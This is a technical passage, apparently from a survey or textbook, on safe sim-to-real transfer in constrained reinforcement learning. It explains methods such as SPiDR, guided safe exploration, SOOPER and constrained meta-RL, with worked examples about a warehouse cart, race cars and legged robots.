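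The algorithm makes few changes to an existing training program. The program still draws a batch of simulators and runs the policy in each. At every step, it also sends the same state and action to $n$ more simulators, which each predict one step ahead. It computes $v$ from these predictions, adds $\kappa v$ to the recorded cost, discards the predictions and continues the run in its original simulator. Any algorithm for constrained problems can learn from the resulting trajectories, and As and colleagues used CRPO, Sauté RL and a Lagrangian method.

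Because $v$ adds variances of different quantities, it depends on their units. Recording the cart's speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second would multiply that part of the penalty by 10,000. A value of $\kappa$ that works for one robot therefore can't be copied to another.

### The race car and the four-legged robot

As and colleagues also tested SPiDR on the race car and the four-legged robot (a Unitree Go1), where ordinary randomisation had exceeded the limit. With the same small number of real trials, SPiDR met the limit on both.

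The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles or leaving a rectangular arena. Each collision incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch counted much less than a crash. SPiDR also earned more reward on the real car than ordinary randomisation, whose policy drove so fast that it often overshot the goal.

The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at each step when any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme joint movements can make the legs collide. The cost is an early warning, so exceeding the limit doesn't necessarily mean that the robot fell or damaged itself. Both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved from simulation to the real robot. When As and colleagues repeated the experiment with PPO instead of their first learning algorithm, SPiDR again met the limit on the real robot, while ordinary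 randomisation met it only in simulation.

With RAMU, the Go1 robot followed the commands in 12% of trials and fell in the rest, whereas it completed every trial with SPiDR. This comparison probably understates what RAMU could do, because RAMU was trained in a single simulator with default settings. Combining it with domain randomisation might improve its transfer, as As and colleagues acknowledge.

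Two simpler alternatives tested by As and colleagues failed to keep the policies within the limit. In a simulated version of the car task, they widened the throttle range used in randomisation from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, and the policies still broke the limit. For the real car, they trained with a stricter cost limit in simulation but no penalty, which lowered the real cost, though not enough. Even a simulated limit of 0 failed, because the learning algorithm couldn't find a policy that met it.

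A stricter limit also applies the same caution everywhere, even where the simulators are accurate, while SPiDR's penalty depends on the state and action. In a task where a cart swings up a pole, the disagreement between the simulators was greatest for strong actions and when the pole was nearly upright, since a small push there can decide which way it falls.

On three simulated walking and running tasks, As and colleagues varied the number of simulators in the ensemble from 1 to 128. With eight or more, the policies stayed within the limit on all three tasks, and the extra predictions lengthened training only slightly for ensembles of up to 32. SPiDR also worked for a policy that received only small greyscale images of the cart and pole, because the training program could still compute the penalty from the simulator's exact state.

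### When every simulator makes the same mistake

SPiDR's safety theorem applies only if the penalty is at least as large as the true mismatch term in the bound. Disagreement between simulators doesn't ensure this. As and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\max_{\xi}D_\xi(s,a)\;\le\;C_1\,v(s,a)+C_2\,\varepsilon+R_n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the real dynamics, and each simulator, may be from the average simulator. $R_n$ allows for the error from sampling only $n$ simulators, and it shrinks as the ensemble grows. The $\varepsilon$ term doesn't.

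Suppose the real warehouse floor slopes towards a shelf, but every simulator has a level floor. When the cart coasts, the simulators all predict the same next state, so $v$ is 0 and there is no penalty for rolling downhill, however large $\kappa$ is. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the predictions always differ by some minimum amount, for example because of random noise. Noise would produce a penalty, but it would be a general safety margin unrelated to the slope. In the earlier example with a bold and a cautious action, the variance is almost the same for both (0.248 and 0.250 if the two outcomes are one unit apart), so the penalty again acts only as a margin.

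The theorem also can't explain why eight simulators are enough, and the evidence that they are comes entirely from experiments. $R_n$ depends on the number of possible states. With eight simulators and as few as nine states, it is already larger than the greatest possible distance between two states, so the inequality gives no useful bound. A robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states.

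Those experiments are more encouraging than the theory. As and colleagues tested six simulated tasks in which the test environment differed from training in ways that the randomisation didn't cover. For the car, only the test simulator included the interaction between tyres and ground. SPiDR met the limit on all six tasks and was the only method to do so for the car. Ordinary randomisation failed on all six. The states where the simulators' predictions differ seem to overlap with those where all the simulators are wrong, perhaps because some states are sensitive to any change in the physics. The overlap isn't perfect, and for a walking humanoid the penalty barely exceeded the actual gap in cost.

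Adding more varied simulators doesn't remove the problem, because the engineer has to think of a property before randomising it. Some methods adjust the ranges automatically, but *Physical AI* points out that they can do this only for properties someone has already chosen.

The choice of $\kappa$ also weakens the claim of zero-shot safety. As and colleagues first estimate the size of $v$ in simulation and pick values of $\kappa$ that make the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test policies on the real system, starting with the largest value and lowering it until the real cost is close to the limit. On the race car they tried 45, 55, 60 and 65, and the policy trained with 45 met the limit while still reaching the goal. They argue that the first deployment is safe if the starting value is large enough, and that later tests only improve performance. That is reasonable, but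 the engineer has to judge what is large enough before seeing any real cost. *Physical AI* recommends that studies report how much real-world adaptation they used, and these tests are part of that adaptation.

### Disturbing the actions instead of the physics

An engineer who doesn't know which properties to vary can disturb the policy's actions instead. If the simulator brakes the cart slightly more or less than the policy commanded, the effect resembles a change in friction or load. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen train a cautious policy, which they call a guide, in a simulator without a task reward. A small bonus for moving around keeps it from learning to stand still. They compare three ways of disturbing its actions: replacing part of each action with random noise, giving control of that part to an adversary that tries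 to increase safety violations, and giving the guide a bonus for acting less predictably.

They prove that a policy which is safe under all dynamics within some distance $\delta$ of the simulator is also safe in the target. The theorem assumes that both environments have the same actions, that the possible target dynamics are bounded, and that the target's states map onto the simulator's without losing information about cost. Because $\delta$ is defined as the largest distance between the simulator and any possible target, the theorem amounts to the claim that a policy which is safe in every possible target is safe in the actual one. It doesn't give the size of $\delta$, and a formula linking the amount of noise to $\delta$ exists only in special cases.

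The experiments measured the effect of noise on a simulated robot that had to avoid hazards under 64 combinations of mass and friction, both ranging from half to one and a half times their normal values. The table shows the guide's cost under the worst combination. A noise weight of 0.29 means noise makes up 29% of each action.

| Noise weight | One fixed hazard (limit 5) | Five moving hazards (limit 8) | Eight hazards and eight vases (limit 25) |
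|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 863 | 537 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 843 | 90 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 91 | 286 |
| 0.29 | 3 | 96 | 859 |
| 0.35 | 135 | 272 | 834 |

(The moving hazards change place between runs, not during them.)

In the easiest task, noise of 0.23 or 0.29 reduced the worst cost from 805 to within the limit. In the other two, no amount of noise was enough, and in the hardest task the guide trained with 0.29 did worse than the one trained without noise. The adversary gave similar results, and its lowest worst-case cost in the easiest task was 38.5. These figures come from one guide per setting, and Zubia and colleagues warn that they don't show which noise weight is best in general. An engineer could use the same kind of grid to choose the best of several trained guides. In the paper, a guide's main purpose is to supervise a second policy as it learns in the target, and the guides that were safest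 by themselves were not always the best at this.

### Recognising the real system while driving

All the policies so far choose actions in the same way whether the floor is slippery or not. Suppose the cart is 1.5 metres from a shelf and moving at 3 metres per second. It should brake at once on a slippery floor, but could wait on a floor with good grip. However much data it is trained on, a policy that can't tell the two floors apart has to be either too slow on the floor with good grip or too fast on the slippery one.

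In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) let the policy infer which environment it is in. A neural network called an encoder summarises recent transitions as a short list of numbers, the latent context. The policy receives this list together with the state. If the cart slows less than expected each time it brakes, the context changes and the policy starts to brake earlier. The policy's weights stay fixed after deployment.

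Early on, the cart has few transitions to go by and its estimate may be wrong. Han and Feng bound the effect as follows:

$$J_C\;\le\;\ell+L_z\,\epsilon(N),$$

where $\epsilon(N)$ is the expected error in the context after $N$ real transitions and $L_z$ is how strongly such an error can change the cost. With a limit of 30 and $L_z=20$, an error of 0.5 allows a cost of 40. Once more data has reduced the error to 0.1, it allows 32.

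To offset this excess, the policy starts out cautious. The algorithm learns a distribution of future costs for each action, not just the average. It then ignores the lowest fraction $\eta$ of those costs, called the risk level, and averages the rest. Suppose an action leads to a future cost of 10 with 80% probability and 60 with 20% probability. With $\eta=0$, its estimated cost is 20, which is within a limit of 30. With $\eta=0.8$, the estimate is 60, so the algorithm looks for a similar action with a lower cost. The algorithm lowers $\eta$ as its estimate of the context improves. It picks each value using tables that Han and Feng prepare in simulation. These tables link the number of transitions to the likely error, and each risk level to the reduction in cost.

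The guarantee that a safe risk level exists doesn't cover the agent's first actions in the real world, because it holds only once the agent has collected enough transitions there. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the range used in training, that the trained policy is safe whatever the true context is, and that the tables from simulation hold in reality. For the last assumption, the theory requires cautious estimates that would cover most environments, but Han and Feng use medians in practice.

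They tested the method in 64 simulated environments that differed from those used in training. "Deployment" in the paper's results means these simulators, not a real machine. The navigation task comes from Safety Gym. In the driving task, a car must keep a safe distance in a line of traffic while smoothing out changes in speed.

| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
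|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in one simulator | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
| Training against disturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Han and Feng's method | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |

Only Han and Feng's method stayed within both limits on average. In their tests, SPiDR's navigation cost was slightly over the limit, though it met the limit on the same task in tests by As and colleagues. As and colleagues changed the robot's mass by at most 5%, while Han and Feng went up to double the normal mass. A method that is safe under a small change may fail under a large one, so SPiDR's published results should be read alongside the size of the change tested.

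Most of the improvement over domain randomisation came from recognising the environment. Without the adjustable risk level, the navigation cost was 10.1, just over the limit. Adjusting the risk level mattered most at the beginning, because without it the cost started above the limit and fell as the robot gathered transitions.

The driving results also go beyond what the theory covers. In training, the car's braking force ranged from 50% to 100% of its default, and in the tests from 20% to 50%. This breaks the assumption that the real system lies within the training range, but the average cost still stayed below the limit. However, each environment stayed the same while the policy was running. A cart that has adapted to a dry floor could be in trouble when it reaches a wet patch, and Han and Feng leave such sudden changes to future work.

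### From a simplified model to the full machine

Engineers sometimes deliberately leave something out of a simulator to make training easier. A drone has to tilt before it can move sideways, and its motors need time to tilt it. In *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026) train a policy in a model where the drone reaches any commanded tilt instantly. On the full model, a conventional controller tracks the policy's commands. The approach works for systems in which the fast part (the tilt) affects the slow part (the position) but not the other way round.

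Their guarantee is a joint chance constraint, so it concerns the probability of staying safe throughout a flight. If training keeps the expected number of unsafe steps in the simple model to at most $\delta$, then the probability that the full drone stays safe throughout is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\bigl(e_0+\beta D\bigr).$$

Here $e_0$ is the initial tilt error, $\alpha$ is the share of the error that remains after each step, and $\beta$ is the share of each change in the commanded tilt that becomes new error. $D$ is the total of all changes in the commanded tilt during the flight. $L$ measures how strongly a tilt error changes the probabilities of the next position and speed.

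For example, let $\delta=0.025$, $\alpha=\beta=0.5$, $L=1$ per radian and $e_0=0$. A policy whose commands change by 0.05 radians in total, about 3 degrees, keeps a guarantee of 92.5%. If they change by 1 radian in total, which a single turn might require, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore stronger for policies that change their commands gently and controllers that follow them quickly.

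Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane and must not cross a vertical boundary. The goal lies on the boundary, so any overshoot is a violation. They varied the speed and damping of the tilt controller and flew the drone from 100 starting points with each combination. It crossed the boundary only when the controller was both slow and poorly damped. For each of the other combinations, zero failures in 100 flights is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 3%.

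These results fit the theorem's main message, but they don't test the bound. The simulated drone's equations contain no random noise, so even a tiny error in the tilt leads to a next state that is impossible under the simple model, and no finite $L$ can describe that. Training also limited the average share of unsafe steps to 2.5%, giving later steps less weight, rather than limiting the expected number of unsafe steps to 0.025. The 2.5% limit would allow about five unsafe steps in a 200-step flight.

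The full model was otherwise perfect, so the experiment leaves out wind, sensor errors and everything else a real drone would meet. For the one error it covers, though, the engineer can check the important quantity, how well the controller tracks tilt commands, before a real drone flies near a wall. The drone can follow a series of these commands in open space while the engineer records its tracking errors.

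## Using a simulator-trained policy to explore the real system safely

Recording a drone's tracking errors works because the engineer already knows what to measure, but usually nobody knows in advance what the simulator gets wrong. For example, if the warehouse floor slopes towards a shelf and every simulated floor is level, more simulated training won't reveal the slope. A few real runs would, because the cart would drift whenever it coasted.

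Real data can also show that a policy is too cautious. A cart trained for friction coefficients from 0.4 to 0.8 has to brake early enough for 0.4. If the real coefficient is 0.7, only measurements on the real floor can justify braking later. Han and Feng's policy partly adjusts to the floor as it drives, but its weights stay fixed, so it can only use behaviour it learned in simulation.

Counting successful runs can miss safety problems. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, points out that after transfer a robot may place objects accurately while exceeding its force limits, or may intervene too late on real hardware. The engineer therefore needs to measure safety violations on the real robot as well as task success.

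Exploring the real system is risky because, as Tangri and Calliess observe, an agent must visit harmful states to learn to avoid them. A cautious policy trained in a simulator reduces this risk. It can drive the cart during the first real runs, when a new policy would do the most damage, and take over later whenever an experiment starts to look dangerous.

### A guide and a student

In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train the cautious policy, which they call the safe guide, before anyone has chosen the real task. The guide receives costs but no task reward in the source task, so one guide can later help with many tasks.

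A guide that only avoids cost could simply stand still. One remedy is to reward unpredictable actions, but a cart that steers left and right at random is unpredictable and barely leaves its starting point. Yang and colleagues therefore add a reward for movement:

$$r^{\delta}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\,\delta\bigl(f(s),f(s')\bigr)\bigr],$$

where $f$ keeps only the relevant part of the state, such as the cart's position, and $\delta$ is a distance. A step that moves the cart 20 centimetres earns 0.2, and standing still earns nothing. A Lagrangian method then maximises this reward within the cost limit. Driving in circles would earn it too, so the formula encourages movement more directly than it encourages visiting new places. Yang and colleagues also keep the reward for unpredictability, which makes a fixed circle less attractive.

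The real state usually includes information that the guide was not trained on, such as the loading bay's position in the warehouse example. A mapping $\Xi$ removes this information to convert each real state $s$ into a source state $\Xi(s)$, which the guide uses to choose actions.

Yang and colleagues prove that a guide which is safe in the source task is also safe in the target if three conditions hold. Both tasks must have the same actions, and the target's cost limit must be at least as high as the source's. The mapping must also preserve safety, meaning that any two real states that it maps to the same state have the same expected future cost for every action and policy. A mapping that omitted the weight of the cart's load would fail this condition, because a heavy cart may need longer to stop.

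The proof also relies on the two tasks having the same safety-related dynamics, so it covers a new destination on the same floor but not a more slippery floor. Later work therefore disturbed the guides' actions during training.

On the real system, the guide collects the first runs, and a second policy, the student, starts learning the real task from them. The safer the student becomes, the less the training pushes it to imitate the guide. Meanwhile, a combined policy selects which of the two acts, so that the student can gradually take over. The guide could not perform the real task because it has no input for the destination.

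Yang and colleagues measure the benefit with the safety jump-start, which is how much closer to the cost limit an agent begins with the guide's help than without it. If the limit is 25, and the average cost in the first runs is 80 for an untrained cart and 15 for a guided one, the jump-start is 55, because reductions below the limit don't count. They also measure how much sooner the agent becomes safe and how much sooner it reaches its best reward.

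They report that guided students solved the target task faster than agents that learned from scratch or adapted a pre-trained policy, and kept expected cost within the task's limit.

### Earlier forms of cautious transfer

Robotics researchers had already tried to limit harm during transfer. In 2017, *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, by David Held and colleagues, limited the expected damage a robot arm could do while learning. Their method predicted how changing the arm's torque limit or updating its policy would affect that damage. For the cart, the equivalent would be a speed cap that rises only when the predicted cost stays within its limit.

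*SafeAPT* (2022) starts with a collection of policies from the simulator, each stored with its simulated trajectory and a safety score. Given a new goal, the algorithm calculates how much reward each stored trajectory would have earned, then begins trials on the real robot. Two Gaussian process models, one for reward and one for safety, rate every policy in the collection. The robot runs the policy with the best combined rating, and the result updates both models, so one trial can change the ratings of many untried policies.

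This is efficient if the collection already contains a good policy. But the algorithm chooses a policy only once per trial, so the selection procedure does not interrupt a policy that starts to go wrong partway through.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2023) trains one policy for the task and a separate backup policy for safety, using the kind of reachability analysis described earlier for shields. It adds a more realistic training environment, the "lab", between the simulator and the real world. During the move from simulator to lab, the backup policy overrides unsafe actions. For the move from lab to reality, the method uses PAC-Bayes theory to give a statistical bound on how well a randomly drawn policy will perform in new environments. The bound depends on the lab environments being representative of the real ones.

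### Deciding when to fall back

SOOPER, the method that Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, propose, uses its backup during learning on the real machine. It has a fixed prior policy, obtained from a simulator or from old data, and an exploring policy that it retrains as real data arrives. At each step the exploring policy proposes an action $a_t$, and the software calculates

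$$\Phi_t=c_{<t}+\gamma_c^{\,t}\,\bar Q_C(s_t,a_t).$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost so far in this run, and $\bar Q_C$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cart takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy. If $\Phi_t$ is below the cost limit $\ell$, the cart takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action.

This is almost the rule that CAPS uses to choose between its fast and cautious policies. The difference is that CAPS takes its cost estimate at face value, while SOOPER adds an allowance for its own ignorance. It learns a model of the real dynamics, predicts runs with that model, and computes

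$$\bar Q_C(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma_c^{\,k}\bigl(c(s_k,a_k)+\lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty about the next state after $n$ episodes and $\lambda$ is a weight. As in SPiDR, the penalty avoids a search for the worst plausible model. In practice, $\sigma_n$ is the disagreement between several neural networks.

Suppose the limit is 20, $\lambda$ is 20, and there is no discounting. The cart has accumulated a cost of 8, and the exploring policy's proposed action would take it into a narrow aisle that the prior policy would avoid.

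| Moment | Cost so far | Predicted future cost | Total uncertainty on the predicted route | $\Phi$ | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the entrance | 8 | 5 | 0.30 | 8 + 5 + 6 = 19 | exploring policy |
| One step inside | 9 | 5 | 0.35 | 9 + 5 + 7 = 21 | prior policy |
| Same place, after several more runs | 9 | 5 | 0.15 | 9 + 5 + 3 = 17 | exploring policy |

In the second row, the prior policy takes over before the cart has used half its budget. This is early enough because the calculation at the entrance assumed that the prior policy would drive from the next step onwards, and the total was still below 20. In the third row, the predicted cost is the same as before but the model's uncertainty has fallen, so the cart may go further into the aisle.

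Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. A single run can still exceed the limit. They leave for future work stricter constraints that would hold with high probability in particular states.

### Planning in a model that ends at the switch

After each round of real driving, SOOPER updates its model with all the data collected so far and trains the exploring policy inside that model. Crashes in the model are only simulated, so the policy can try anything. But a policy trained only to maximise reward would keep choosing actions that the prior policy would have to replace.

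SOOPER therefore ends an imagined run when the switch would occur and gives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point. Suppose the prior policy alone would make three deliveries. Driving fast through the narrow aisle leads to one delivery before the switch and an estimated two more under the prior policy, so it gains nothing. Driving through slowly avoids the switch and leads to five deliveries. The exploring policy learns to drive through slowly, even though its reward includes no cost.

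Because the planning problem has no separate cost limit, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it, with no multiplier to adjust. Wendl and colleagues tested the early endings by removing them on two tasks, swinging up a pole on a cart and driving a simulated race car. Costs remained high without the endings, but with them costs fell and the prior policy took over less often as training went on. In another test, they kept the switch but trained the exploring policy directly on cost with CRPO. The agent still learned safely, but it learned more slowly and ended with less reward.

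The exploring policy also needs a reason to visit places where the model is uncertain. During planning, SOOPER adds a bonus to the reward at each step $t$:

$$\bigl(\gamma^{t}\lambda_{\text{explore}}+\sqrt{\gamma^{t}}\,\lambda_{\text{expand}}\bigr)\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The first part encourages the cart to look for more reward. The second encourages it to collect data that will let more policies pass the safety check, even where the expected reward is low. The second part fades more slowly: with $\gamma=0.99$, it keeps 8% of its initial weight at step 500, while the first keeps less than 1%.

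With ActSafe, which ignores the task reward during its first phase, the cart might make no deliveries for a long time. SOOPER pursues the task from the start, which allows Wendl and colleagues to bound the total reward lost during learning:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl(J(\pi^*)-J(\bar\pi_n)\bigr)\;\le\;O\bigl(\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}\bigr).$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy that meets the limit, $\bar\pi_n$ is the combination of exploring and prior policies used in episode $n$, and $\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The average loss per episode would shrink as $1/\sqrt{N}$ if $\Gamma$ were constant, but $\Gamma$ grows with the amount of data, at a rate that depends on how irregular the dynamics may be. If it grows as fast as the seventh root of $N$, the bound grows in proportion to $N$ and no longer shows that the cart improves.

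### From changed simulators to a real race car

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks: the pole on a cart, a two-legged walker, a humanoid, a navigation task from Safety Gym and the race car. They trained the prior policies with SPiDR, the method of As and colleagues, under altered dynamics. Depending on the task, they changed properties such as pole length, motor strength or floor friction, or left out the tyre physics. Learning then continued in the original simulator, which stood in for the real system.

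The experiments compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a Lagrangian method, and with SAILR, an earlier method that also switches to a backup policy. All four methods started from the same prior policies, and each experiment used five random seeds. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it also improved on the prior policy about as much as, or more than, any other method that met the limit. Each recorded cost was normally an average over 128 runs, so these results don't show how high the cost was in the worst individual runs.

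SOOPER also stayed within the limit on the pole task when its only input was small greyscale images. For this version, Wendl and colleagues first trained an image network under altered dynamics, and SOOPER built its model on the network's output.

In another experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained the prior policy offline on 2 million transitions from a Safety Gym navigation task. They used MOPO, which learns a model from the data and penalises uncertain predictions, combined with a Lagrangian method for the cost limit. This policy met the limit but left room for improvement. SOOPER then improved it online, earning more reward than the other methods while staying within the limit. An engineer with a good safety dataset could therefore start real exploration without a simulator.

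The hardware test used a small race car and a task like the one in the experiment by Vignola and colleagues, with a goal behind three tyres and a higher cost for harder collisions. Both the car's commands and the motion capture measurements were delayed. Starting from a prior policy trained in a physics simulator, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward and kept the cost within the limit during training. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds and report the average and standard error.

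They then combined simulation, offline learning and online exploration. The simulator-trained policy first drove the real car to record 25,000 transitions. MOPO trained a new prior policy on these recordings, and SOOPER improved that policy on the car, again staying within the limit. This is one of the few experiments to take a policy from a simulator, through real data, to further learning on the same machine, though the machine was a toy-sized car in an arena with external cameras.

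The prior policy was useful as a starting point for learning as well as a fallback in danger. On the navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the size of the goal, which made it harder to find, and kept a prior policy trained with the larger goal. An agent that started with this policy and kept improving it learned the new task. Agents whose exploring policy started from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, even when they could fall back on the same prior policy. Replacing the fallback with a hand-written rule that only brakes also kept the robot safe but slowed its learning.

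### If the prior policy is not safe

SOOPER's guarantee assumes a prior policy that is safe under the real dynamics, not only in the simulator. If the pessimistic estimate is above the limit at the first step, the rule switches to the prior policy even if that policy is unsafe, and the cart has no safer policy to fall back on.

The formal assumption is stronger still. The prior policy must have an expected future cost no higher than that of the best policy that meets the limit, from every state, including states the prior policy would never enter by itself. A policy trained to drive slowly down wide aisles might do badly if it had to take over at full speed in a narrow one. The switching rule can prevent this only if the cost estimate correctly predicts that the prior policy would do badly there.

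A prior policy that is too cautious is easier to correct than one that is not cautious enough. On a harder navigation task, Wendl and colleagues started SOOPER from three prior policies, each trained for a different-sized gap between simulator and target. The policies' initial rewards differed, but SOOPER reached the best performance from all three without exceeding the limit. An engineer who is unsure how wrong the simulator is is therefore probably better off choosing the more cautious policy.

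### If the uncertainty estimate is wrong

The theorem also assumes calibrated uncertainty, meaning that with high probability, the real next state lies within $\beta_n\sigma_n$ of the model's prediction for all states and actions simultaneously. Several networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong, just as several simulators can all have a level floor when the real floor slopes.

Data from a cautious policy makes this more likely, because it may contain no accidents. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) trained models of a four-legged robot on 10,000 recorded rows, none of which included a fall. The models predicted held-out recordings accurately. But when new policies ran inside models with a single network, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 test episodes outside the learned models.

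In that study, the failed policies' imagined states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the data than those of a policy that the original model's developers had supplied. A good uncertainty estimate should be large at such distances, so SOOPER's penalty might have exposed the problem. But a single network has no disagreement to measure. When the researchers rebuilt the model on the same data with five separate prediction heads, it predicted a fall in every imagined episode by about step 17. That was a warning, but a model that predicts falls this early in every episode isn't necessarily well calibrated either. The lack of accidents in the data could also affect SOOPER's cost estimates, because the practical version learns the cost function as well as the dynamics. If the prior policy never touches a shelf, the networks might all predict zero cost for driving near shelves.

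A larger penalty gives more protection, but the value in the theorem is usually impractical. It is

$$\lambda=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma_c}{1-\gamma_c}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{d})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the state, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in the real dynamics, and $\bar C$ is at least the largest cost per step. Take $\bar C=1$, $\gamma_c=0.99$, $d=4$, $\beta=2$ and $\sigma=0.1$. Then $\lambda$ is 5,940, and a model uncertainty of just 0.001 adds about 5.9 to the cost of every step, although no real step can cost more than 1. The total would pass a limit of 20 at once, and the prior policy would drive the whole run.

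In practice, the engineer has to choose a smaller weight. When Wendl and colleagues varied it on the pole task, the agent met the limit more consistently with larger values and earned more reward with smaller ones. As with $\kappa$ for SPiDR, the weight is difficult to choose on a real machine because a trial with too small a value could cause an accident.

The theorem also doesn't cover several of the tests, because it requires the cost to change smoothly with the state. In the navigation and race car tasks, the cost jumps as soon as the robot touches an obstacle or crosses a boundary. The theorem also assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state. In simulation, SOOPER still met the limit with uniform noise of up to 0.25 added to actions that range from −1 to 1, so moderate violations of the noise assumption may do little harm.

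### Someone has to reset the machine

SOOPER learns in episodes. After a fixed number of steps, the run ends and the agent starts again from a new initial state. Resetting takes no effort in a simulator, but with a real car, somebody has to carry it back to the start or a separate controller has to drive it there safely.

The reset also limits how much can go wrong. Each episode has its own cost budget, so a cart with a limit of 20 may incur an expected cost of 20 in each of 200 training episodes, or 4,000 in total. If a collision damages the cart's brakes, returning it to the start doesn't repair them, and the dynamics in the next episode will differ from those in the model. A warehouse cart that works all day comes close to learning from one continuous run without resets, which Wendl and colleagues name as an open problem.

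### How much real data safe adaptation needs

Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, bound the number of real steps needed to explore an unknown real system after an agent has trained on many simulated versions of the problem. They assume that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulators.

In simulation, their algorithm selects a set of representative environments and learns a nearly optimal policy for each. It also learns one safe policy that meets the limit in all of them. On the real system, it picks the policy with the highest predicted reward as its candidate, then mixes it with the safe one:

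$$\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{safe}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{candidate}}.$$

At the start of each run, the algorithm chooses the candidate policy with probability $\alpha$ and the safe policy otherwise, and follows it until the run ends. At first $\alpha$ is 0. After enough runs, the algorithm compares the average real reward and cost with the values predicted in simulation. If the differences are larger than sampling error and the expected modelling error can explain, it discards the candidate and tries the next. Otherwise, it raises $\alpha$.

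Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every mixture meets the constraint. The constraint is again on the average cost, so individual runs can still exceed the limit. Suppose the limit is 20, the safe policy's expected cost is 10 and the candidate's could be 100. With $\alpha=0.1$, the mixture's expected cost is $0.9\times10+0.1\times100=19$, within the limit. But in one run out of ten, on average, the candidate controls the whole run with no fallback. SOOPER would be a better choice for a cart because its fallback can take over in the middle of a run.

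To find a policy whose reward is within about $\varepsilon$ of the best, the algorithm needs at most roughly

$$\frac{\mathcal{C}}{\xi^2\,\varepsilon^2\,(1-\gamma)^5}$$

real steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. The safety margin $\xi$ is how far below the limit a single policy can keep the expected cost in every possible environment. $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of environments needed so that nearly every possible real system closely resembles at least one of them.

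The best earlier bound for a method that explores safely and learns a model without practicing in a simulator has $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$ in place of $\mathcal{C}$, where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. For a grid of 49 squares with four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is about 96,000. For a robot with continuous sensor readings, it is infinite, while $\mathcal{C}$ can be finite.

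However, $\mathcal{C}$ can also become very large, because the allowed mismatch shrinks with $\varepsilon$, in proportion to $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. If the engineer is unsure about $d$ properties and draws each uniformly from a range, $\mathcal{C}$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^d$. With friction, load and motor delay all uncertain, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the whole bound by 32. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that simulated training offers little benefit in such cases, yet drawing several properties from uniform ranges is a common form of domain randomisation. Narrowing the ranges first with harmless measurements, such as weighing the load, would reduce $\mathcal{C}$.

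The bound is also far too large to use for planning how long to run the real system. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\xi=\varepsilon=1$, the factor multiplying $\mathcal{C}$ is already 10 billion steps, which would take a cart making ten decisions a second more than 30 years. Most real problems are presumably easier than this, but Ni and Kamgarpour also prove a matching lower bound: for some families of problems, any algorithm needs about as many samples. A much better general guarantee would therefore require further assumptions. A larger safety margin $\xi$ reduces the data required, since halving $\xi$ at least quadruples both bounds.

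Their experiment was much smaller than one would expect from these numbers. An agent had to cross a seven-by-seven grid in which some of its moves went in random directions. The best route was a short one between two unsafe areas when few moves were random, and a longer one around the edge when more were. The agent didn't know how often its moves would be random, but it had practised with a range of frequencies. Over ten test environments, the new method and three others all stayed within the limit, and the new method lost about half as much reward while learning as the best of the others.

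Finding a safe policy was easy in this grid because a policy that met the limit with the most random movement also met it with less. A warehouse may have no single worst setting. The slippery floor could be worst for stopping in front of a shelf, while a heavy load is worst for turning without tipping over, so the cart would need a starting policy that is safe in both conditions.

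## Testing a new policy before it is allowed to act

SOOPER and the mixing method of Ni and Kamgarpour both learn a new policy's cost by letting it control the system some of the time. An engineer whose cart already runs safely can instead estimate the new policy's real cost from recorded runs of the old one, and deploy the new policy only if it passes a test. Without such a test, according to Tangri and Calliess, engineers decide by judgement or by trial runs of the new policy.

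### Reweighting recorded runs

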